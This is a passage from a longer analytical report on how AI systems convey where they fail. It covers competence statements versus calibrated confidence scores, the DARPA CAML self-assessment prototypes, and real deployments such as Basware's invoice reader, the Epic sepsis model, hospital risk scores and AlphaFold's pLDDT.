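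A short description of where a system fails includes some cases where it works and misses some where it fails. This recreates the two-sided errors that Marvin's players found so hard to learn. The best description is therefore the shortest one that still separates good performance from bad sharply enough to change the decision. How sharply it must separate them depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

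An operator must also be able to recognize the condition before acting. In the traffic-light experiment, every participant received a card that listed the AI's accuracy for different kinds of image. Accuracy was 90 percent for images with more than five traffic lights, 62 percent for those with one to four, and 86 percent for those with none. But the participants' task was to decide whether an image contained a traffic light, so they would have had to solve it before they knew which figure applied. The card also gave 83 percent for images without cars, which was closer to the average but which people could use. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the computer identified the weak cases, so participants did not have to recognize them.

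### When the description goes out of date

A clear description of where a system fails is useful only as long as the system keeps failing in the same places. In a second paper on the assembly-line game, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) replaced Marvin halfway through 150 rounds with a version that was right 85 percent of the time instead of 80. For some players, the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players earned more than those whose Marvin never changed. For others, the new version also failed on objects the old one had got right, and they earned less than players who had no update, despite its higher accuracy.

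The payoffs show how costly an outdated rule can be. Suppose the new failures all lie outside the old region. A player who follows the old rule computes the 20 percent of objects that used to be a problem and accepts the other 80 percent. Marvin is now right on 65 of those 80 and wrong on 15, so the player earns an average of

$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents}$$

per object, down from 3.2 cents before the update. Accepting everything would earn 1 cent. The old rule has become worse than no rule, and a new accuracy figure of 85 percent gives the player no hint of this.

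Ordinary retraining can change where a model fails. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. Performance improved in all six comparisons, but the new models were right on only 40 to 76 percent of the cases the old models had got right. Engineers can penalize new errors during training, and a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a drastic change, so a routine update may preserve more of the correct answers. Still, a competence statement needs to name the version it describes, and somebody has to repeat the tests after each update.

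Confidence scores can go out of date too, but engineers can recalibrate them without the operator having to learn anything. When a system's failure region changes, everyone who learned the old one has to unlearn it.

### Silence about everything else

An incomplete list of a system's weak spots can do harm if it makes people rely on the system more everywhere else. An operator told only that a detector is weak at dusk may pay less attention in daylight and miss its failures in snow. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, relying on the AI more elsewhere was the right response, because it was 95 percent accurate on everything without a warning. The AI had only two weak spots, and both were described, so the results can't show how much harm an omission would do.

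People may assume that a system works well where nobody has tested it, since they readily assumed that an AI would do well across all four trivia subjects. The obvious precaution is to list what hasn't been tested, as the statement about the obstacle detector does, but none of these experiments compared descriptions with and without such a list.

### Would a good score have done as well?

Very few experiments directly compare descriptions with calibrated scores. Cabrera and colleagues showed no confidence scores, and they attached each description to the cases it applied to. "20% accurate for this type" next to a photograph of a woodpecker is very close to a confidence score of 0.2, so a defender of scores could fairly count the result as support for scores calibrated within groups. In the StarCraft study, the explanations came with a plot of the AI's confidence, so nobody can tell how much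 each contributed.

The traffic-light experiment comes closest to a comparison. Everyone saw the AI's confidence score for each image, and people who took the lessons did better than people who had only the score and the card. This suggests that the lessons helped people beyond what the scores did, but Mozannar and colleagues did not set out to test whether people without the lessons would have done as well if the scores had been better calibrated.

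Most of these experiments also tested descriptions in the setting where scores work best. Participants decided about one review, bird or photograph at a time, with the AI's output already in front of them. The dispatcher has to choose a vehicle before any outputs exist. The StarCraft players who decided whether to hand over a group of marines, and the people who bid to use the diagram tool, were closer to the dispatcher's position. But the bidders had seen only examples, and the StarCraft players had no alternative system. An experiment on the dispatcher's problem would have people choose between systems for a job in stated conditions. Some would get average scores from past runs, and others would get a description of where each system fails.

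## Prototypes that report their own competence

In the experiments described so far, people relied on researchers, a separate program or their own mistakes to learn where a system fails. DARPA's CAML program funded systems that would work this out and report it themselves. Two of its four contractors, BAE Systems and SRI International, have published enough to show how their prototypes work. So has a group led from the University of Colorado Boulder, with colleagues at the aerospace company RTX. The group credits DARPA funding in some of its work.

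### Conditions and strategies in a simulated car

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes BAE's prototype, in which a neural network estimates the distance to obstacles in images from a simulated self-driving car. Any obstacle within 8 meters requires a maneuver. BAE generated 80,000 images in a robot simulator, in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

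A second system assesses the network. It first learns its own list of conditions with a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a method best known for sorting documents into topics by the words they contain. Here, small visual features replace the words, and each image becomes a mixture of topics, such as 60 percent topic 3 and 40 percent topic 9. The method infers the number of topics from the data. Planer and Sierchio found that the conditions were much more useful when the system also received measurements of the network's behavior and performance while learning the topics.

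Allen (2021), who led the BAE project, acknowledges in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* that a topic may not mean anything to a person. Allen describes an earlier version of the prototype in which another network supplied some of the labels. That network gave the label "volcano" to a topic that was common in a simulated lava landscape. The label makes sense, but a topic that combines wet asphalt, low light and tree trunks would be hard to name.

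The system also learns strategies. In DARPA's example, a strategy was a readable rule such as driving slowly on dirt roads. BAE's strategies are groups of similar activation patterns, the numbers inside the network as it processes an image. If the network normally uses strategy 1 in darkness and strategy 8 in sunshine, then using strategy 8 at night is a warning that it may be processing the image incorrectly.

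Allen tried this on a simulated chase in which a trained agent pursued a faster target. She recorded 702 internal values during each game and sorted the games into 13 groups. Some groups matched recognizable tactics, such as head-on approaches and L-shaped maneuvers, and three contained only wins. But Allen chose 13 partly because that number best separated wins from losses, so the separation looks somewhat stronger than it is.

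Allen also measured "commitment", or how little the activations fluctuated during a game, and found significantly more of it in games the agent won. This may partly reflect game length, because fluctuations add up over time and a quick capture leaves less time for them. The calculation used data from the whole game, so an operator could not have used it as a warning.

In the last step, separate models use the topics in a new image to predict the network's strategy and performance. The earlier prototype showed the result to an operator. For one image, it found 8,312 similar training images and good past and predicted performance, and summarized the situation as "suitable" and "familiar". Allen describes how this might help an analyst searching 1,000 images for airplanes. The system could flag 100 images unlike anything in the training data and another 10 on which it expected to perform poorly,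 leaving 890 for the machine. Separating the two warnings is useful because the 100 unfamiliar images need new training data, while the other 10 may just be hard.

### A readable summary or an accurate one

BAE used four measures to evaluate the assessment system in the second year of the program.

| Measure | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that control competence | Over 95% |
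| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution of strategies |
| Fidelity | Whether performance falls in the range expected under given conditions | 80% for a short summary, 99% with the full learned conditions |
| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | No score given |

Measuring coverage requires a correct list of conditions to compare against. Engineers can write one for a simulator, since they decide what to vary, but nobody has a complete list for a real street. The rise in correctness from 90 to 100 percent is less impressive than it looks, because giving a distribution such as "strategy 1 in 70 percent of cases, strategy 8 in the rest" is easier than naming the strategy for each image.

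The two fidelity figures matter most for competence statements. Planer and Sierchio calculated fidelity with the Brier score but don't explain how they turned it into a percentage. The simplest possibility is that they subtracted the score from one, which would make the Brier scores 0.20 for the short summary and 0.01 for the full conditions. Giving a probability of 0.5 every time, which requires no information, would score 0.25, or a fidelity of 75 percent. On this reading, the short summary did only slightly better than that.

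The difference of 0.19 would then be mostly grouping loss, provided both sets of estimates were calibrated. The summary covered only a few combinations of conditions, and each would have grouped images on which the network nearly always succeeded with images on which it nearly always failed. If BAE calculated the percentages differently, the loss could be smaller, but the summary was still clearly less accurate.

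An operator could read the short summary before a run and plan around it. The full conditions are a mixture of topics for each image. An operator could hardly read them, and they don't exist until the camera has taken the image. The 99 percent figure therefore applies to something close to a confidence score, and the 80 percent figure to something close to a competence statement.

This suggests that making the summary readable made it much less accurate, but two figures from one prototype can't establish how much accuracy a readable summary has to lose. Different conditions might have produced an equally short summary with higher fidelity. Measuring how fidelity changes as the summary grows from two conditions to five or ten would help, since an operator might gladly read three more lines if they raised fidelity from 80 to 95 percent.

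Both figures may also be too favorable. BAE measured the network's competence on its training images. A network usually makes fewer errors on those than on new images, and the pattern of its errors may also differ. All the images came from a simulator, so the results are not evidence that the system would detect the limits of its competence in real snow.

Reliability comes closest to what an operator needs. The operator sets a requirement that includes a condition, a task and a standard, such as Planer and Sierchio's example "when sunny, 99% of obstacles must be detected in time to avoid them". The assessment system recognizes that it is sunny, estimates how likely the network is to mistake a close obstacle for one far enough away to continue, and suggests an alternative when failure is likely. Planer and Sierchio say their continuing research focuses on reliability and on extending the approach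 to drone swarms.

### Five factors of machine self-confidence

Where BAE started with conditions, Israelsen and colleagues started with a standard. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides a machine's confidence in a task into five factors:

- Alignment with user intent: did the machine turn the user's instructions into the right goals?
- Model quality: does its model of the world match what it observes?
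- Solver quality: is its planning method good enough for this task?
- Outcome assessment: is the plan likely to produce results that meet the standard?
- Past experience: how did it do on similar tasks?

Separating the factors can help an operator see what to change. In the doughnut truck example, adding a distant stop lowers the outcome assessment, and the operator could allow more time. If the planning program tries too few routes, solver quality falls, and the remedy is more computation.

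For the outcome assessment, the truck simulates its plan many times and compares the results with a standard set by the evaluator, such as arriving within 60 minutes. Let G be the average amount by which the simulated runs beat the standard, counting a run that misses it as zero. Let L be the average amount by which they miss it, counting a run that beats it as zero. In the simplest version, the assessment is

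$$I_O = \frac{G-L}{G+L},$$

which runs from −1 to 1.

Two trucks could both meet the 60-minute limit in 80 percent of simulated runs and still receive different assessments. If the first arrives 5 minutes early when it meets the limit and 20 minutes late when it doesn't, G is 0.8 × 5 = 4, L is 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the assessment is 0. If the second arrives 20 minutes early when it meets the limit and 5 minutes late when it doesn't, G is 16, L is 1, and the assessment is 15/17, or about 0.88.

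The outcome assessment is therefore not a probability of success, so nobody can check its calibration by counting successes. It is useful to someone who cares how late the doughnuts are, but it would mislead someone who only needs them within the hour, because the two trucks are equally likely to arrive by then. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that counts only whether a run meets the standard. With success probability p, this version gives 2p − 1, or 0.6 for both trucks, from which the operator can recover the 80 percent chance of success.

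The standard is separate from the rewards that guide the truck's planning. Designers might set those rewards at +1,000 for reaching the destination and −1,000 for meeting the motorcycle gang. Israelsen and colleagues note that these numbers are partly arbitrary and that an average reward can hide rare disasters. Because the standard is separate, a dispatcher can ask about lateness without redesigning the planner.

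Israelsen and colleagues worked out only outcome assessment and solver quality in detail, because a planning program already produces most of the data for these two factors. The program can simulate its own plan, and engineers can compare its plans with those of a trusted planner. The other factors are harder to calculate. To assess its alignment with user intent, the machine would need to measure how well it had understood a person. To use past experience, it would have to decide which earlier tasks were similar enough, and this is the reference class problem again. To assess model quality, it would have to compare the model's predictions with observations, most of which arrive only after the task has begun.

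### Reassessing after a surprise

The Colorado group later used those observations to decide when a robot should update its outcome assessment. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) measured how unexpected an observation was with a "surprise index", the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. Suppose the robot's model gives a probability of 0.70 to seeing two craters, 0.20 to one, 0.07 to three and 0.03 to four. If the robot sees three, the index is 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so it runs its simulations again. If it sees one, the index is 0.10 and it keeps its current assessment.

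Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that chose among three destinations. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made it veer off course. In one version of the task, the robot knew where all the obstacles were. In the other, the obstacles moved after ten steps and the robot had to discover this on the way. They compared three strategies in each version, with 100 deliveries per strategy. The robot either picked a destination at random, picked the one with the highest confidence before setting out, or picked by confidence and then reassessed after surprises.

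When the obstacles stayed in place, both kinds of assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between the two. When the obstacles moved, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In a second experiment, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared, so an operator could also learn that a task had become easier.

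These are good results for reassessment, but the robot only had to rank three destinations. It would have made the same choices if all its confidence values had been 20 points too high. Its simulator also used the same movement rules as the test environment and could be wrong only about the obstacles.

A follow-up, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tried the method on a physical robot and treated the surprise index as a measure of model quality, which gave the group a third factor. The average index was 0.91 when the robot drove over sandbags that were in its model, 0.60 when the sandbags were unexpected, and 0.26 when a box blocked its path. In ten demonstrations, the robot set out with high confidence, met a cardboard box and reported "very bad confidence". After the supervisor drove it around the box, it reported "very good confidence" and finished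 on its own. The paper's first author played the supervisor, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not how other operators would use it.

Reassessment can be slow. In the simulated tests, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, but a new outcome assessment took 46 seconds on average, for a trip meant to take at most 60 seconds of driving. Each assessment also used only ten simulated runs, and even if the simulator is perfect, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent.

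Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied outcome assessment to an uncrewed aircraft and found that the method could detect changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve critical mission outcomes.

### What operators did with the robot's reports

The group's main evidence about operators comes from online experiments. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 people guided a simulated robot past craters and debris. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abort the task. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received reports from an outcome assessment based on 100 simulations, and others received random reports.

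Failures decreased significantly with informed reports, but people also aborted more tasks. People lost three bonus points for an abort and five for a failure, so aborting was better than letting the robot continue only if the robot had more than a 60 percent chance of failing. The drop in failures doesn't establish that people aborted the right tasks. The statistical test also treated more than 900 tasks as independent, although each person did several, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

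People tended to follow both accurate and inaccurate reports. This is a strong argument for calibration, or at least for checking reports against outcomes before showing them. The published tests of failures and trust compared informed reports only with no reports. Comparing them with random reports as well would have shown how much accuracy helped.

Informed reports did not significantly increase people's trust in the robot's capability or reliability, whereas better driving increased both kinds of trust considerably. Half the participants had a robot that moved at random half the time. As the paper describes the method, the simulations behind the reports assumed that the robot would follow its intended policy. If so, even the informed reports did not account for the random moves and would have been too confident for these robots.

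A second paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), also reports an online navigation study. In that study, the robot's self-assessments helped people judge when to rely on it, improved performance and increased trust. Both papers support giving operators a report before a task, but neither compares the report with a description of the conditions in which the robot fails.

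Draper, an engineering company that worked with the Colorado group, says one question behind their joint work is how anyone can know whether a system's assessment of its own capabilities is accurate. The accuracy of an outcome assessment depends largely on the simulator, because the robot can't simulate a crater that isn't in its model.

### Conditions found by clustering behavior

SRI studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) describes one trained to fight a battle in StarCraft II. The agent began with infantry, either Marines or Marauders, and had to destroy an enemy command center. It could capture a factory to gain siege tanks, or a starport to gain attack aircraft called Banshees. The Banshees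 were especially valuable because they could fly over obstacles and the command center had no air defenses.

In 1,000 randomly varied battles, the agent destroyed the command center 36 percent of the time, lost all its units 25 percent of the time and ran out of time in the rest. To find out what made the difference, Sequeira and colleagues scored every moment of every battle on five "interestingness" dimensions, each scaled to run from −1 to 1:

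- Value is the agent's own estimate of how good its position is.
- Confidence is how strongly the agent favors some actions over others.
- Goal conduciveness is how fast value is rising or falling.
- Incongruity is the gap between the rewards and values the agent expected and those it got.
- Riskiness is meant to be the difference in consequences between the best and worst actions.

This agent had no estimate of each action's consequences, so Sequeira and colleagues based riskiness on the gap in probability between its two most likely actions. That made riskiness very similar to confidence, and a high value did not necessarily mean the agent was in danger.

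Sequeira and colleagues then clustered the battles by how the five dimensions changed over time, without using the battles' results. The method stretched and compressed each sequence to line up similar patterns, so it could match a slow battle with a fast one. They described what happened in each of seven clusters.

| What typically happened | Average value | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
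| Marauders attacked the command center or a secondary target and failed | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders gained siege tanks, then wandered around | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines attacked an unprotected command center, or died attacking a secondary target | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marines gained siege tanks and died in another attack, and the tanks wandered around | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Marines gained Banshees, which destroyed the command center | 0.04 | 0.36 |
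| The same, but all the Marines died (three battles) | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Marines destroyed both secondary targets, gained siege tanks, then wandered around | −0.65 | −0.25 |

The clusters showed differences between battles that the overall success rate of 36 percent does not. They separated battles that began with Marines from those that began with Marauders, although the method had no labels for either. They also showed that the agent did well with Banshees but had not learned what to do with siege tanks.

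An operator can know in advance which infantry the agent has and whether there is a starport to capture, but whether the agent will get the aircraft depends on how the battle goes. Sequeira and colleagues also don't give a success rate for each cluster, so an operator would learn that a starport helps but not whether it raises the chance of success to 50 percent or 90 percent.

Confidence alone would have been a poor guide, because it measures decisiveness, and an agent can be decisive about a bad plan. Confidence was almost as high in the cluster that included Marines dying at a secondary target as in the cluster where Banshees destroyed the command center.

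Changes in confidence were more informative. In one battle, the agent's confidence in using its Banshee aircraft suddenly dropped, and further analysis linked the drop to the aircraft turning away from the command center while the ground troops fought enemy Marauders. Sequeira and colleagues suggest keeping the ground troops out of fights once the agent has aircraft. An operator could not get such specific advice from a single score for the whole battle.

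Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, added two dimensions, including familiarity. A situation is more familiar the more closely several separately trained models agree on what will happen next. They could calculate familiarity only for an agent that controlled a hopping one-legged robot, because the other agents they studied had no such set of models. The hopping agent performed very well and its average familiarity was close to 1, yet its average confidence was −0.8. The StarCraft agent, which reached its goal in 36 percent of battles, had an average confidence of about 0. Comparing the two by confidence would therefore wrongly suggest that the StarCraft agent was more competent at its task.

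The same paper clustered 1,000 runs of the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to break bricks. Each run ended when the agent lost a life. One cluster contained 451 mostly early runs with an average score of 12, and another contained 226 early runs with an average score of 318. The clusters don't show what separates these two groups before a run starts, which someone deciding whether to use the agent would want to know. The 70 runs in a third cluster all had the same score and length, so they were probably repeats of one sequence of play. The 1,000 runs therefore provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would.

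Neither SRI paper tested the analysis on users. In an earlier study, Sequeira and Gervasio showed people video clips of moments that stood out on different dimensions. Some dimensions conveyed an agent's abilities better than others, and seeing a variety of them helped people understand what the agent could and couldn't do.

### What is public, and what kind of report it is

Little is public about the work of the other two CAML contractors, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and Raytheon BBN. Israelsen works at RTX, which owns Raytheon BBN, but at a different research center, so the Colorado framework is not a substitute for BBN's results. There seems to be no public comparison of the four contractors' systems or account of how the planned demonstrations on military platforms went. DARPA lists the program as complete, but that doesn't show whether any of the armed forces adopted the results.

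Of the published outputs, BAE's short summary is the clearest competence statement, because it relates performance to conditions that an operator can know before a run. BAE's prediction for each image is closer to a confidence score, even though it uses learned conditions. The words "suitable" and "familiar" also apply to one image at a time, and an operator can't tell from them what would make the next image unsuitable.

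The Colorado outcome assessment is also a single number, and translating it into "good confidence" adds no conditions. But it describes a whole task, refers to a standard that the operator can change, and is available before departure, so a dispatcher could use it to compare two routes. SRI's dimensions are numbers that describe single moments. The cluster descriptions name conditions but include neither success rates nor a required standard, and the researchers wrote them after examining the battles.

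None of the three prototypes lists untested conditions in words. BAE's count of similar training images and SRI's familiarity score can indicate that a situation is new, but only once the system is in it or somebody has a recording of it to test.

An operator could build a competence statement from the Colorado method by repeating the simulation under different conditions. The 72,657 trials needed for the earlier example of 243 combinations would take about four days, at about 4.6 seconds per simulated run. But the resulting table would describe the robot's performance in the simulator. In the ten demonstrations, the robot set out with high confidence because its simulator did not contain the cardboard box.

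## Scores and stated limits in systems in use

The prototypes produced their reports mostly in simulators. Companies, hospitals and laboratories already rely on something simpler in daily work, either a score attached to each output or a written limit on where a system may be used.

### An invoice reader where a score was enough

Basware, a Finnish software company, sells a system that reads PDF invoices. Six image models each produce a heatmap of where a field, such as the tax or the total, is likely to be on the page, and the system reads the text there. If its confidence in five important fields is high enough, it processes the invoice automatically. Otherwise a person inspects it, which reduces profits.

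Basware's confidence estimate depended mainly on how many of the six models agreed, a measure with only six possible values. Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023), in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, built a finer-grained estimate. Small networks compare the six heatmaps for each field, and another program turns 255 numbers per invoice into a single score for whether all five fields are right, which is then recalibrated. The researchers built the method using 90 percent of about 240,000 real invoices and tested it on the rest.

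The new score would have raised the share of test invoices handled automatically from 65.6 to 73.2 percent at the precision Basware required in production. About 1,800 more of the 24,000 test invoices would have been automated, leaving 22 percent fewer for people to inspect. The error rate among automated invoices would have stayed the same, so the number of errors would have risen by about 12 percent along with the volume. These figures come from past invoices, not from a measurement after the new score went live.

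The recalibrated scores were almost perfectly calibrated, but the gain probably came from better ranking. The new score was much better at placing right readings above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.911 against 0.795. If recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged, the system accepts the same invoices once the threshold is set for the same precision. Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge that this use doesn't strictly require calibration, though calibration makes the threshold easier to choose. They add that uncalibrated scores need a new threshold whenever the data shift or the model is retrained. Calibrated scores avoid this only if they stay calibrated, and the laboratory tests under distribution shift give little reason to assume they will.

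Still, a score is close to ideal for this job. The decision comes after the system has read the invoice, so the score is available in time. The alternative is always to have a person read the invoice, and that always works. Basware handles so many invoices that it can plan around an average error rate, and a mistake in one is presumably a nuisance rather than a disaster. People had also already labeled a large sample, though some of their labels were wrong.

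The sample reflected the mix of invoice layouts that the system processes, but it included only single-page invoices with layouts the system recognized. Those two restrictions are a small competence statement, and a program can enforce them by counting pages and checking for a known layout. Within them, the score could still be too high for one supplier's unusual invoices and too low for another's. Errors that balance out overall might be acceptable to Basware but would still be a problem for the first supplier.

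### Risk scores that move between hospitals

A hospital's patients may not resemble those used to develop a model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons why one good test result is never enough to validate a model: patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and patients and measurements change over time.

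A model can lose its calibration while still ranking patients well. This happened in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011 with EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start, its average predicted risk was 5.6 percent and 4.1 percent of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6 percent while deaths had fallen to 2.8 percent, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. But its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

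Researchers built models to predict kidney injury using patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The models continued to rank patients by risk about equally well, with an AUROC around 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Recalibrating on recent patients is a suitable fix for this error. A hospital that uses the scores only to decide which patients to see first may not notice the error, but a hospital that acts above a fixed risk will. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, a doctor suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10 percent, so a model that overestimates the risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies.

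Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks patients badly. One network predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, this fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The network's performance had depended heavily on how the hospital handled its patients, so its scores could become useless in a hospital that sends everyone to the same scanner.

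A lower AUROC doesn't always mean that a model has got worse. In a test of 104 models of heart disease risk, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

Van Calster and colleagues say that calibration is usually more fragile than ranking. When researchers tested a model of COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, there were on average 0.65 deaths for every death it predicted. In a new group of patients, the plausible range for this ratio was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model couldn't have known whether it would overestimate or underestimate the risk.

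### One sepsis model, several questions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, released a model in 2018 that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the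 study.

Much of the gap came from how each side tested the model. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was less useful to hospitals and patients.

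In a later test, the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). If a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test, a model can get a good AUROC by picking up on the order itself. "Predicts sepsis" therefore covers at least two tasks, confirming a suspicion and raising one. The model had some skill at confirming suspicions but apparently none at raising them, which is when an early warning is most useful.

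Performance also varied by hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Among nine hospitals in one network, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. An operator at the hospital with the lowest AUROC would have learned little about performance there from the average, and even less from Epic's figures.

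Epic released a second version in 2022, a new type of model that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each made this adjustment. It performed better than the first version in all four. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to the score that flagged 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

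| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

Michigan and Emory use the same product, but if Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Even perfectly calibrated scores can need different thresholds where patients differ, so this doesn't prove poor calibration. But a hospital can't adopt advice such as "act on scores above 30" from another hospital without testing it locally.

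The last column suggests a condition that operators could state. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in the hospital, which is harder to predict. The pattern across the four systems fits this explanation, but the systems differ in many other ways, and the study didn't report results separately for the emergency department and the wards. Operators would need those separate results to include the condition in a competence statement, because for now it is only a reasonable guess.

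The model already comes with one such line. Epic recommends disregarding scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine test. Software can check this condition automatically, so it is a much better limit than one a nurse has to remember. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a result. They made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases catches about 54 percent of all cases at Emory and 42 percent at Michigan. The AUROC of 0.82 doesn't account for the excluded cases, and a hospital that is slow with blood tests would need to know that before relying on the model.

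### AlphaFold's confidence and the questions it doesn't cover

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It gives each amino acid, or residue, a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms will match those in an experimental structure. A pLDDT of 90 therefore doesn't mean a 90 percent chance of being right, so calibration in the sense used for the obstacle detector doesn't apply directly. The closest equivalent is that the estimate should be neither too high nor too low on average, and the developers found that it was neither.

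Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions for 102 proteins with maps of electron density from X-ray experiments, prepared without reference to previously published structures. They also measured the distance between the predicted and published positions of each residue's central carbon atom, in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter.

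| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score is clearly informative. To judge whether a 10 percent rate of large errors is high, Terwilliger and colleagues measured how much proteins vary anyway. They compared 926 pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms and found that 5 percent of positions differed by more than 2 Å. Flexibility may therefore explain some of AlphaFold's apparent errors, but not all. Terwilliger and colleagues advise treating the predictions as hypotheses and checking important details by experiment.

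Terwilliger and colleagues checked AlphaFold's predictions for the 733 residues that the original publications mentioned by name, which are likely to be the ones that matter most to biologists. In 7 percent of them, the predicted side chain (the part of an amino acid that sticks out from the protein's backbone) was clearly incompatible with the experimental data, the same share as among residues in general.

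A confidence score can be accurate on the question it addresses but no help with another. Many proteins consist of several compact units, called domains, and AlphaFold's pLDDT score measures confidence in the predicted structure within each one. EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a guide from the European institute that hosts the AlphaFold database, warns that high scores in every domain don't imply confidence in the domains' relative positions. AlphaFold has a separate score for those positions. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* describes a protein involved in responding to DNA damage, whose two domains appear close together in the predicted structure even though their placement is essentially random according to the separate score.

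Other questions have no score at all, such as whether a protein keeps its predicted structure without its partner. A protein called 4E-BP2 has a stable helical structure only when it is attached to its partner. AlphaFold predicts that structure with high confidence, probably because the attached form was in its training data. The score would mislead someone studying the protein alone, but not someone studying the attached form. AlphaFold 3, a later version that accepts other molecules as input, still has this problem. According to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, it predicts the closed form of one family of enzymes whether or not the molecule that closes them is present.

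A score below 50 is also ambiguous, because the region may have no fixed structure in nature, or it may have one that AlphaFold lacks the information to predict. A drug designer would abandon the region in the first case and might order an experiment in the second.

Written limits give users some of the information that the score can't. UNIST, a South Korean university, quotes the database's statement that AlphaFold "has not been validated for predicting the effect of mutations." EMBL-EBI's *License Disclaimer* restricts the data to "theoretical modelling only" and says they are no substitute for medical advice. FEBS Network's *AlphaFold protein structure predictions* lists further limits, for example that the database's models omit metals, drug-like molecules and other non-protein parts.

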